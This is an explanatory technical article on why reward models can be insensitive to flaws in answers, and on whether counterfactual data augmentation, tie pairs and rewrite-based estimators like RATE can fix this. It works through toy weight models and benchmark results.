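# Counterfactual data augmentation for reward models: can it repair insensitivity to flaws?

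## What does it mean for a reward model to be insensitive to a flaw?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several drafts, so a flaw that doesn't lower the score tends to remain in the finished product. One proposed repair is counterfactual data augmentation. Developers add training examples in which a person or, more often, another language model has edited an answer to make it better or worse in a known respect, such as by inserting a false claim. It is much less clear whether this also helps with flaws that nobody thought to insert.

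### How a reward model learns

The training data consists of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The label comes from a human rater or from another model standing in for one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. Developers copy a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs one number, and train the copy to predict which answer the raters chose. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the labels. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, then

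$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across all pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself. For the same reason, the model learns only from the ways the two answers in a pair differ.

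Developers put the result to work in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model as it is: it writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. The reward is still there implicitly, as Lambert and colleagues set out:

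$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The problems described below therefore apply to DPO too, because a language model trained with DPO also fails to learn whatever a reward model fails to learn from the same pairs.

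### Two different faults

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows both faults. A publicly available reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly named quantum superposition and got 4.48. The second was identical except that it wrongly named quantum entanglement, and it got 4.47. The third repeated the error, added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", and got 4.66.

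The drop from 4.48 to 4.47 shows insensitivity, because the score hardly moves when the answer gets worse in a way that matters. Accuracy is a quality attribute, a property that makes an answer better or worse, yet the loss of accuracy lowered the score by only 0.01. The rise to 4.66 shows a different fault, which is that the model rewards a spurious attribute. Preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, but the extra clause did not improve this one. Lists, headings and emojis are other spurious attributes.

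A reward model's score should stay the same when an edit changes only the wording of an answer, and should change when an edit changes the meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) call the first property robustness and contrast it with the second, sensitivity. A model that gave every answer a score of 3 would be perfectly robust but useless, because it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. The paper's experiment showed a milder version of this trade-off. They trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, and it became more robust to altered test answers, but its accuracy on the unaltered pairs of one difficult test set fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

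Still, the faults often occur together, and the training data explains much of this. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts showing that the longer answer is the chosen one in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A model that always preferred the longer answer would therefore be right that often without using the content. That is not far below what a good reward model can achieve, because human raters disagree so much that accuracy on several older test sets reaches at most 60–70%, according to Lambert and colleagues. Length is also easy to detect, while finding a false claim takes knowledge. Once a model can predict most of the labels from length, little error remains to train it to detect false claims.

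A toy model makes the logic more exact. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $r = w_1 \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_2 \cdot \text{length}$. The score difference within a pair is then

$$w_1 \cdot (\text{difference in accuracy}) + w_2 \cdot (\text{difference in length})$$

If both answers are equally accurate, the first term is zero whatever $w_1$ is. The pair fits equally well with a $w_1$ of zero, ten or minus ten, so pairs like this give no evidence about how much accuracy matters, however many there are.

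A reward model can also fail to learn about accuracy when accuracy does vary in the data, if the more accurate answer is always longer in proportion to the difference in accuracy. The data then fixes only a combination of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a model that rewards length alone fits the labels as well as one that rewards accuracy alone. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes "reward confusion" more generally to limited preference data that cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. An edited pair that differs only in accuracy would distinguish the two models, which is the basic idea behind adding such pairs.

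Real reward models are more complicated than a weighted sum of two attributes. They start from a language model that has already learned a lot about truth and style, and their attributes share parameters, so training on a pair about one attribute can shift the score for another. A reward model can therefore be sensitive to a flaw even when the preference data contains no information about it, but the labels then do nothing to correct whatever sensitivity the model started with.

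### How researchers measure the faults

The most common measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench, the standard general test, uses this measure on 2,985 core pairs in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and a model that guesses at random gets 50%. Some pairs isolate a specific fault, such as correct code paired with a buggy solution to the same task. Others pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model, and those answers differ in many ways at once.

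RM-Bench applies the same measure to more controlled pairs. For its chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then a version with a factual error, and human annotators checked both. They also produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Matching every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. Pairs in the same style mostly measure sensitivity to the error, while pairs in which the wrong answer has the fancier style also measure the influence of a spurious attribute. The best model of 2024 by average score got 74.7% with matched styles and 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

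Those figures are out of date. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8% overall on RM-Bench. Its developers improved the training data through curation, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. So reward models are not inevitably insensitive to the errors in this benchmark.

However, ranking accuracy ignores the size of the score gap. It counts the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat, at 4.48 and 4.47, as a success because the correct one scored higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the correct answer is only 50.25%. Measuring the gap can therefore reveal insensitivity that accuracy misses. One model's scores may spread over two points and another's over twenty, so a gap is only meaningful relative to other gaps from the same model.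 *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in one part of its test. For a request like "Name a color of the rainbow", it checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Why a good average can hide the problem

A test might have 1,000 pairs, including 50 in which one response is worse only because it lacks a caveat. A reward model that is insensitive to missing caveats but otherwise perfect will get about 25 of those 50 right by chance and score about 97.5% overall. If the test has no such pairs, the model will score 100%. *RightDiff* (2026) makes this criticism of RewardBench, saying that it rarely exposes insensitivity to subtle differences in content.

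A reward model with a high average score can still be much weaker on some types of question than others. Each question in RewardBench 2 has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The same Skywork model had the highest average in the table Malik and colleagues published, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Another model in the table averaged 76.7% but scored only 37.2% on precise instructions.

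A reward model can also score well because of a quirk in the test. Wu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box, while every incorrect one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so some of the apparent sensitivity to mathematical errors was a preference for the boxed format. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found similar fragility in 21 of the 26 reward models it tested with altered prompts and restyled answers.

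### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measures how much reward models memorise each preference pair in their training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova used two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (57,900 pairs, with answers from 21 language models) and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs, with all answers from one model). For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it five times. They measured memorisation of a pair by how much better the model predicted its label when trained on that pair than when not. They then looked for properties of the answers, raters and datasets that correlated with memorisation.

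Being in the training data helped most on the easy pairs, where the raters had a strong preference. Ideally, the model would handle the obvious cases with general rules and rely on memory only for the close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that training lowers its loss by widening score gaps where it is safe to do so. That may be right, but the Bradley-Terry formula alone doesn't guarantee it, because a pair influences training less as its score gap grows. The researchers call for more work on the formula's role.

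Other memorised properties were specific to the dataset. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written the answer. In Community Alignment, a group of less educated raters stood out, most likely because nearly all of them had joined in a separate wave of recruitment. Neither property is much help to a reward model in judging what makes an answer good.

On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on simple rules, giving higher scores to longer and more complex answers and to answers that complied with the request. They could get exceptions to these rules right only by memorising them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised region contained many brief chosen answers, some only a single word. Chosen refusals were also heavily memorised.

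The exact amounts call for caution. The reward models had only about a billion parameters, though a smaller run with three billion gave similar results. The researchers also deliberately trained them for three passes over the data, when one gave the best accuracy, and this inflates memorisation compared with normal practice. The links are also only correlations. But the models fell back on length and compliance for pairs outside the training data, where they would have to detect a subtle flaw from the response itself.

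### When margins and accuracy come apart

Another study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), deliberately swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A separate experiment with 50 human raters motivated this test. On some trials, the answer they had rejected was presented as their own choice, and the raters missed 91% of these switches. If people so often fail to notice that their choice has been reversed, some of the labels in ordinary datasets are probably unstable too.

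Wu trained two reward models of different sizes on the damaged data and tested them on clean pairs. The average score gap between better and worse answers had halved by the time 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy barely reacted. For the smaller model the figures were:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Preferences that flipped |
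|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 (down to chance) | 44% |

The score gap between two answers can shrink without changing which one ranks first. If raters prefer answer A nine times out of ten, the corresponding score gap is 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then swapped at random, A wins only 74% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.05, but A still ranks first. A shrinking gap is therefore partly what we should expect from a properly fitted reward model when its labels get noisier, and it isn't proof of harm.

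The last column of the table and a best-of-N test are better evidence of harm. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, had the damaged reward models choose among them, and graded the choices with the undamaged model. The benefit of choosing fell from 0.335 points with clean labels to roughly zero at 50% corruption. Shrinking every gap between scores in proportion would not change which answer ranks first, so this loss must come from changes in the ranking. The damaged models' own scores kept rising as N grew, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. They had to rise, because the maximum of a larger sample is never lower, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

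When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the widest gaps. Pairs that differ by one subtle flaw are likely to have narrow gaps, so the labels that matter most for learning about such flaws may also be the least reliable. At 50% corruption, the labels were pure noise and contained no information about length, but the scores still tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.39). This tendency probably came from the underlying language model. If so, a bias toward length in that model can affect the scores when the reward model learns nothing from the data.

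### When the bad examples are missing

Public robot datasets are an extreme case of training data that leaves something out, because they consist almost entirely of successes. Failures are costly, sometimes dangerous, and of little use to a robot that learns by imitation. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which argues for collecting more "bad" robot data, tested three recent reward models that score videos of robots at work. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' rewards rose throughout. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while the rewards from two of the models kept rising. Visible progress usually accompanies success, so it acts as a spurious attribute here, and the scores don't reflect the flaw, which in the first video is the collision.

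In a larger set of human-rated trials, the models ranked pairs of videos the same way people did 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects. For using tools, where quality depends more on how the robot does the job, agreement was 52–62%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Tian and colleagues note that people judged these behaviours correctly without feeling any forces, in reply to the possible objection that the models lack touch or sound rather than examples of failure. They also added such examples to the prompt of one model, a general vision-language model that scores videos. Written descriptions of typical failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for a failed attempt raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. This was prompting rather than training, and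 the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so it is evidence that examples help with failures similar to those the model has been shown.

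## How does a perturbed pair change what the model learns?

A perturbed pair is an answer and an edited version of it, meant to differ in one attribute. The idea comes from text classification, where a program sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews.

### Where the idea came from

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) used the name "counterfactual data augmentation" for copying each training sentence and swapping its gendered words, based on a dictionary of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". The swap shouldn't change anything that matters, so the added sentences train a model to ignore gender.

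In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected edits that changed the correct label. They asked crowd workers to reverse the opinion in IMDb film reviews, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker turned a "worst ever" scene into a "wildest ever" scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers collected edited versions of 2,440 reviews, 1,707 of them for training. They paid 65 cents per edit, and the whole study, including a second task, cost $10,778.

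They then trained several classifiers on different mixtures of the data. These are the results for a small neural network that had no earlier language training (a Bi-LSTM):

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79% | 56% |
| 1,700 edited | 63% | 89% |
| 1,700 of each | 82% | 92% |
| 3,400 originals | 80% | 60% |

With two possible labels, 56% is close to guessing. Doubling the number of original reviews barely helped (last row), so the gain didn't come from having twice as much data.

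The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. In the original reviews, "romantic" tended to occur in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, so the classifier gave both words large weights. Neither word expresses an opinion, and the workers left both unchanged. After editing, each original review that contained "horror" was paired with a version that had the same word and the opposite label. The two examples pushed the weight in opposite directions, so "horror" no longer predicted the label.

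The second task, classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open, shows the same effect. Given only the second sentence, a classifier should do no better than chance, about 35%, but one trained on 8,300 original examples got 60% by relying on a shortcut. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the same number of examples, including edits that kept the second sentence and changed the label, accuracy fell to 44%, an improvement because it means the classifier relied less on the shortcut.

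The 92% may overstate how well the method works in general, because workers from the same pool, following the same instructions, edited both the training and test reviews. On a fairer test, using Amazon and Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, training on the mixed data did better than training on the same quantity of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. The share of edited examples also matters. A linear classifier reached 87% on edited reviews when originals and edits were equally common in its training data, but only 76% when the researchers added the 1,707 edits to 19,000 originals.

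BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, scored 82% on edited reviews without edited training data and 95% with it. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, so they may gain less from edited data than the small network did.

When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26%. A single edit therefore covers only some of the wording that carries an opinion. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this limit, which is discussed in a later section.

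Much of the editing has since been automated. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than the human edits did. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its own edits in response to feedback. Better edits correlated with better classifiers, strongly for a news dataset but only moderately for the two datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

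### A reward model with three weights

Adding relevance to the earlier toy model gives a score with three weights:

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{relevance} + w_2 \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_3 \cdot \text{length}$$

For each preference pair, let $d$ be the list of differences, chosen answer minus rejected answer. A pair in which the chosen answer is one unit more relevant and one unit longer, but no more accurate, has $d = (1, 0, 1)$. The score gap is $w \cdot d$, meaning each weight times its difference, added up. Minimising the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(w \cdot d)$, by small steps gives the update

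$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\, d$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, set to 1 from here on. The factor $1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. A pair that the model already ranks with confidence therefore has little effect.

Suppose every original pair has $d = (1, 0, 1)$ and the weights start at zero. The model then gives each ranking a probability of one half, so the first step adds half of $d$ and the weights become $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. A second step takes them to about $(0.77, 0, 0.77)$. The accuracy weight stays at zero because every step adds a multiple of $d$, and the accuracy entry of $d$ is zero.

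If two answers differ only in accuracy, the gap is zero and the model gives each a 50% chance of being the better one. If the correct answer is also half a unit shorter, the gap is −0.38, and the model gives the wrong answer a 59% chance.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) contains a general version of this point. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the paper bounds how far the learned weights can be from the true ones, but it measures that distance using the feature differences in the training pairs. If no pair differs in accuracy, an error of any size in the accuracy weight doesn't count towards the measured distance, apart from the effect of a small constant added for technical reasons.

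Relevance and length always rise together here, so the data don't determine their separate weights, as with accuracy and length in the earlier toy model. Weights of $(0, 0, 1.54)$, which reward only length, would fit exactly as well as $(0.77, 0, 0.77)$. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary training can't always determine whether a superficial property influences the labels. The proof uses this case of perfect correlation.

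### Adding an edited answer

A developer who notices that the model ignores accuracy could add a pair in which one answer is a more accurate version of the other. The ideal pair would have $d = (0, 1, 0)$, but accuracy edits often make an answer longer too. In an example from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a language model was asked to make an answer about the causes of global warming more accurate, and it added explanations, such as how darker land surfaces absorb more radiation.

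So take $d = (0, 1, 0.5)$, where the more accurate answer is also half a unit longer. To see the effect of this pair alone, start again from zero weights. One step gives

$$w = 0.5 \times (0, 1, 0.5) = (0,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)$$

The model is now sensitive to accuracy. If two answers differ only by one unit of accuracy, it gives the better one a 62% chance of winning, up from 50%. But the edit also changed length, and the model learned a bias toward longer answers from this off-target change. An extra unit of length alone raises an answer's score by a quarter of a point.

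More training on the same pair doesn't help. Every step is a multiple of the same $d$, so the length weight stays at half the accuracy weight, and a wrong answer more than two units longer than the right one still scores higher.

An earlier version of the Srivastava paper (2025) has a more encouraging theoretical result. Under its assumptions, the number of examples needed to find the true weights depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and hardly at all on the number of spurious ones. However, the proof assumes that changing a quality attribute doesn't affect the spurious attributes, and the length increase in this example breaks that assumption.

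An edited film review counteracted the weight on "horror" because it put the same word under the opposite label. With a preference pair, however, the model learns from the difference between the two answers, so any feature they share cancels out. Even a perfect accuracy edit, with $d = (0, 1, 0)$, therefore leaves an existing length weight unchanged. It may indirectly slow that weight's growth by helping the model rank original pairs in which the better answer was both longer and more accurate, but it provides no direct evidence that length is irrelevant.

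### Tie pairs

One way to supply that evidence is to add two answers that differ in length and label them equally good. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the same label. People compared short video clips of a program's behaviour, and when they marked two clips as equally good, the training target was one half for each.

Let $D$ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The loss would be $-\log\sigma(D)$ if the first answer had won and $-\log\sigma(-D)$ if the second had. A tie takes half of each:

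$$L_{\text{tie}}(D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(D) + \log\sigma(-D)\big]$$

The slope of $\log\sigma(D)$ is $1 - \sigma(D)$, and the slope of $\log\sigma(-D)$ is $-\sigma(D)$. Adding the two and multiplying by minus one half gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{dD} = \sigma(D) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The slope is positive when the first answer scores higher and negative when the second does, so training always pulls the two scores together. When the scores are equal, the slope is zero and the loss is at its minimum of $\log 2$, or about 0.693. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses this minimum to explain why training on games with many ties ended at a higher loss. A developer who adds many tie pairs should therefore expect a higher average loss, even if the model has improved.

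With weights $(0, 0.5, 0.25)$, a tie pair in which one answer is a unit longer has a gap of 0.25. The slope is about 0.06, so one step lowers the length weight from 0.25 to 0.19 and leaves the accuracy weight unchanged. For small gaps the slope is roughly a quarter of the gap, so each further step removes about a quarter of the remaining length weight.

In practice, the training data would include both pairs. After five steps on the accuracy edit alone, the accuracy weight is 1.47 and the length weight is 0.73. If each step also includes the tie pair, the weights are 1.50 and 0.40, and the length weight is falling while the accuracy weight is still rising.

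Srivastava and colleagues combine the two losses in a method called Crome, which a later section describes. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign and would push tied scores apart, contrary to their stated aim.) Before training, they discard added pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. They keep a tie pair only if that model's predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from one half. The distance from one half is the slope just derived, so this rule removes the tie pairs that would have had the least effect.

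### What each kind of pair contributes

The table starts from the same weights each time, $(0, 0.5, 0.25)$, and shows the result of one step on each kind of pair.

| Added pair | $d$ (relevance, accuracy, length) | New accuracy weight | New length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is more accurate | (0, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Better answer is more accurate and longer | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.42 |
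| Better answer is more accurate and shorter | (0, 1, −0.5) | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Tie, with one answer longer | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The first two rows cover both upgraded answers, where the edit improves a poor answer, and degraded answers, where it damages a good one. In both cases the better version is more accurate, and the model becomes more sensitive to accuracy. The two kinds of edit have the same effect in this toy model. A real reward model might learn different things from them, because noticing a mistake in an otherwise excellent answer may be a different skill from noticing an improvement in a bad one.

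The third row, which reverses the usual correlation between quality and length, has the largest effect on both weights. Such pairs aren't hard to produce. An editor can insert a false sentence into a good answer, which makes the worse version longer, or tighten a rambling answer without losing anything. This reversal is also the closest match to what happened with "horror" in the film reviews.

However, reversed pairs can overshoot. A second step on the same pair takes the length weight to −0.10, and the model starts to reward brevity for its own sake. To avoid this, a developer has to balance the reversed pairs with pairs in which the better answer is longer. Tie pairs don't have this problem, because their effect on the weight disappears as it approaches zero.

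### Why tie pairs can't create sensitivity

Tie pairs alone can't teach a model to reward accuracy, even if they teach it to ignore length, formatting and tone. A model that gives every answer the same score already has the lowest possible loss on every tie pair. If all the weights are zero, every gap and every slope is zero, so the weights don't change. And a tie pair whose answers are equally accurate has a zero in the accuracy place of $d$, so it can't change the accuracy weight whatever the other weights are.

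The one exception is a tie between answers with different strengths. Suppose the model already values relevance, and people judge a more relevant answer and a more accurate one equally good. Training will lower the weight on relevance and raise the weight on accuracy to make the scores equal. But the model needs some sensitivity to begin with, and the answers must really differ in accuracy. In tie pairs meant to remove a bias toward length, they don't differ in accuracy.

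Mistaken ties can even make a model less sensitive. If a paraphrase is one unit shorter than the original answer and also slightly less accurate, the "tie" has $d = (0, 0.2, 1)$. From the same starting weights, one step lowers the accuracy weight by about 0.02. That is small, but a training set may contain thousands of such pairs. Something similar may have happened in *reWordBench*, where paraphrase training made a reward model more robust but less accurate on a difficult test.

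Changing how much each original pair counts has the same limitation as adding ties. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes superficial edits to the chosen answer, such as removing formatting, and measures how much the score gap changes. If it changes a lot, the pair gets less weight at that point in training, down to a minimum of 0.1. The edited answers are used only for this check, never as training pairs. With a four-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the fancier style. Weights fixed before training lowered accuracy to 38.5%, so the checks had to be repeated as the model changed.

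That gain is useful and requires no new labels, but 50% is still only chance. In the three-weight model, the method multiplies each step by a number between 0.1 and 1. This can slow the growth of the length weight and let pairs with real information about accuracy count for relatively more. But if no original pair differs in accuracy, every step for the accuracy weight is zero, so multiplying it by any number leaves that weight at zero.

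Srivastava and colleagues provide the clearest direct comparison of edited pairs with and without ties. They trained one model with only upgraded and degraded answers, and four more that also had various kinds of tie pairs. The figures are percentage-point gains over RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, which adds answers from other questions instead of edited ones.

| Added to the original data | Gain on RewardBench | Gain on reWordBench |
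|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs only | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Plus ties under an unrelated question | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Plus paraphrase ties | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Plus ties between an answer and a rival rewritten to match its quality | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Plus a mixture of the first and third kinds of tie | 4.6 | 11.3 |

Only the mixture did better than edited pairs alone on both tests, so the paper's figures don't quite support its claim that every kind of tie pair was an improvement. Edited pairs alone produced most of the gain, even on reWordBench, which tests whether a model ignores changes that don't matter. The three-weight model wouldn't predict that from clean accuracy edits, because they leave the length weight untouched. The edits may not have been clean, and some may have happened to reverse a spurious correlation, as a conciseness edit does when it makes the better answer shorter.

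## How are the edited answers made, and do they change only one thing?

Language models make edits far more cheaply than crowd workers, whom Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per edit. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model produce about 600,000 edited answers for roughly $120, or 0.02 cents each. At that price a developer can edit a whole preference dataset several times, but nobody will read most of the edited answers.

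### From an attribute to a labelled pair

Srivastava and colleagues print the global-warming example from the previous section in full. The request is "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?", and the original data contains a chosen and a rejected answer to it. The oracle model, the language model that names the attributes and writes the edits, first lists five attributes that matter for this request and weights them by importance: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

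It then improves the rejected answer and worsens the chosen one, one attribute at a time, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. A language model compares the two versions and returns "Pass" or "Fail". The label comes from the instruction, so if an edit fails and the check misses it, a wrong label enters the training data.

### What a perfect edit would be

An answer depends on the prompt and on many background causes, such as its author's knowledge and habits, and chance. The ideal counterfactual is the answer that the same background causes would have produced if one attribute had been different. Srivastava and colleagues write it as $A_{(C_j \leftarrow c')}(u)$, where $u$ stands for the background causes, $C_j$ for the attribute and $c'$ for its new value. Nobody can observe this answer, and an editing model has only the finished text to work from, so its edit is a guess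 at what the alternative would have looked like.

The phrase "changing one thing" is ambiguous. The definition above allows any further changes that the edit requires, so if a more accurate explanation needs more words, the ideal version is longer too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the two answers are identical except for the attribute. This suits reward models better, because they learn from a difference in length whether or not the extra words were necessary. But no such pair exists for some attributes, such as completeness, because an answer can't become more complete without containing something new.

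### What else changed in the global-warming answer

The rejected answer was a table with two descriptions totalling 49 words, followed by the line "See Table 1 for additional information", which referred to nothing. The descriptions contained no obvious error, so the accuracy "upgrade" consisted of the added explanations mentioned earlier. These lengthened the descriptions to 87 words, and the edited answer also left out the line about Table 1.

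The oracle model's own notes list dead references as a fault of clarity and format, and they count explaining the mechanism towards completeness and clarity as well as accuracy. By those notes, this one edit improved four attributes, and it also made the answer longer. The check asked whether accuracy alone had changed, and the result was "Pass". Other edits in the example had off-target changes too:

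| Instruction | What else changed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raise accuracy | Descriptions grew by 38 words; dead reference disappeared | Pass |
| Lower completeness | Both descriptions disappeared, so the answer explained nothing | Pass |
| Lower clarity | The explanation of how gases trap heat disappeared, so the answer was less complete | Pass |
| Lower conciseness | A new sentence contradicted the one before it | Pass |
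| Raise conciseness | The table's column headings disappeared | Fail |

The chosen answer about forests claimed that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but the edit added a contradictory statement that sunlight is "reflected back" once the trees are gone. The edit was meant only to make the answer wordier, but it also made it less accurate.

All four upgrades that passed the check made the answer longer. Training on pairs like these would strengthen a bias toward length, as in the three-weight model. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but Srivastava and colleagues expect some spurious attributes to change along with the quality attributes. This is one of their reasons for adding tie pairs.

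Larger studies also find unintended changes. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) examines people's texts after language models such as GPT-3.5 rewrote them. Classifiers that predict a writer's traits from text rated the writers as older after the rewriting, by 1.09 standard deviations, and as more concerned with morality, by 0.61. Newer models may change texts in different ways, but a developer who checks only length and formatting would miss changes of this kind.

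### RATE: comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to measure how much a reward model responds to an attribute even when the edits are imperfect. A model that rewrites an answer to change one attribute also tidies the text, so the difference between the original's score and the rewrite's score includes the effect of the tidying.

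They demonstrated the problem with an attribute that shouldn't matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

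RATE adds a second rewrite, which changes the attribute back. This rewrite began "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" and also scored −5.6. Both versions have now been through GPT-4o and neither has typos. The difference between their scores is zero, which is correct.

To see why this works, let $q$ be the part of the score that stays fixed, $a$ the effect of the attribute, $n$ the effect of the original's incidental features (here, the typos) and $e$ the effect of the incidental features that a rewrite leaves behind. An original with the attribute scores $q+a+n$, its rewrite without the attribute scores $q+e$, and the rewrite of the rewrite scores $q+a+e$. So

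$$\text{one rewrite: } (q+a+n)-(q+e) = a+n-e$$

$$\text{two rewrites: } (q+a+e)-(q+e) = a$$

The error $n-e$ cancels. In practice $e$ varies from one rewrite to the next, so RATE averages over many answers.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the off-target changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so GPT-4o mustn't correct typos more often when it removes the attribute than when it adds it. Second, the effect of these changes on the score must add to the effect of the attribute. If a reward model penalised typos only in positive reviews, the errors wouldn't cancel. Under these assumptions, the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

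As Reber and colleagues added more typos, RATE's estimate for vowels stayed near zero, while the one-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of average scores without rewriting both drifted further below zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the "reward model" and about 9,000 film reviews. Length shouldn't affect the classifier's output, but they selected the reviews so that positive ones were long increasingly often, from 50% to 100% of the time. The simple comparison showed a growing effect of length. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the one-rewrite estimate drifted slightly. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness in 5,148 answers. The true effect was unknown, but RATE's estimate again changed much less than the simple comparison's as the mix of answers changed.

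For several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be largely an artefact of how people measure it. The paper prints the scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of informal explanations written by internet users. Across those eight, longer versions score an average of 0.019 points higher when originals are compared with single rewrites, and 0.002 points higher when the two rewrites are compared with each other. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the difference arises because GPT-4o polished the casual writing, which raised the score.

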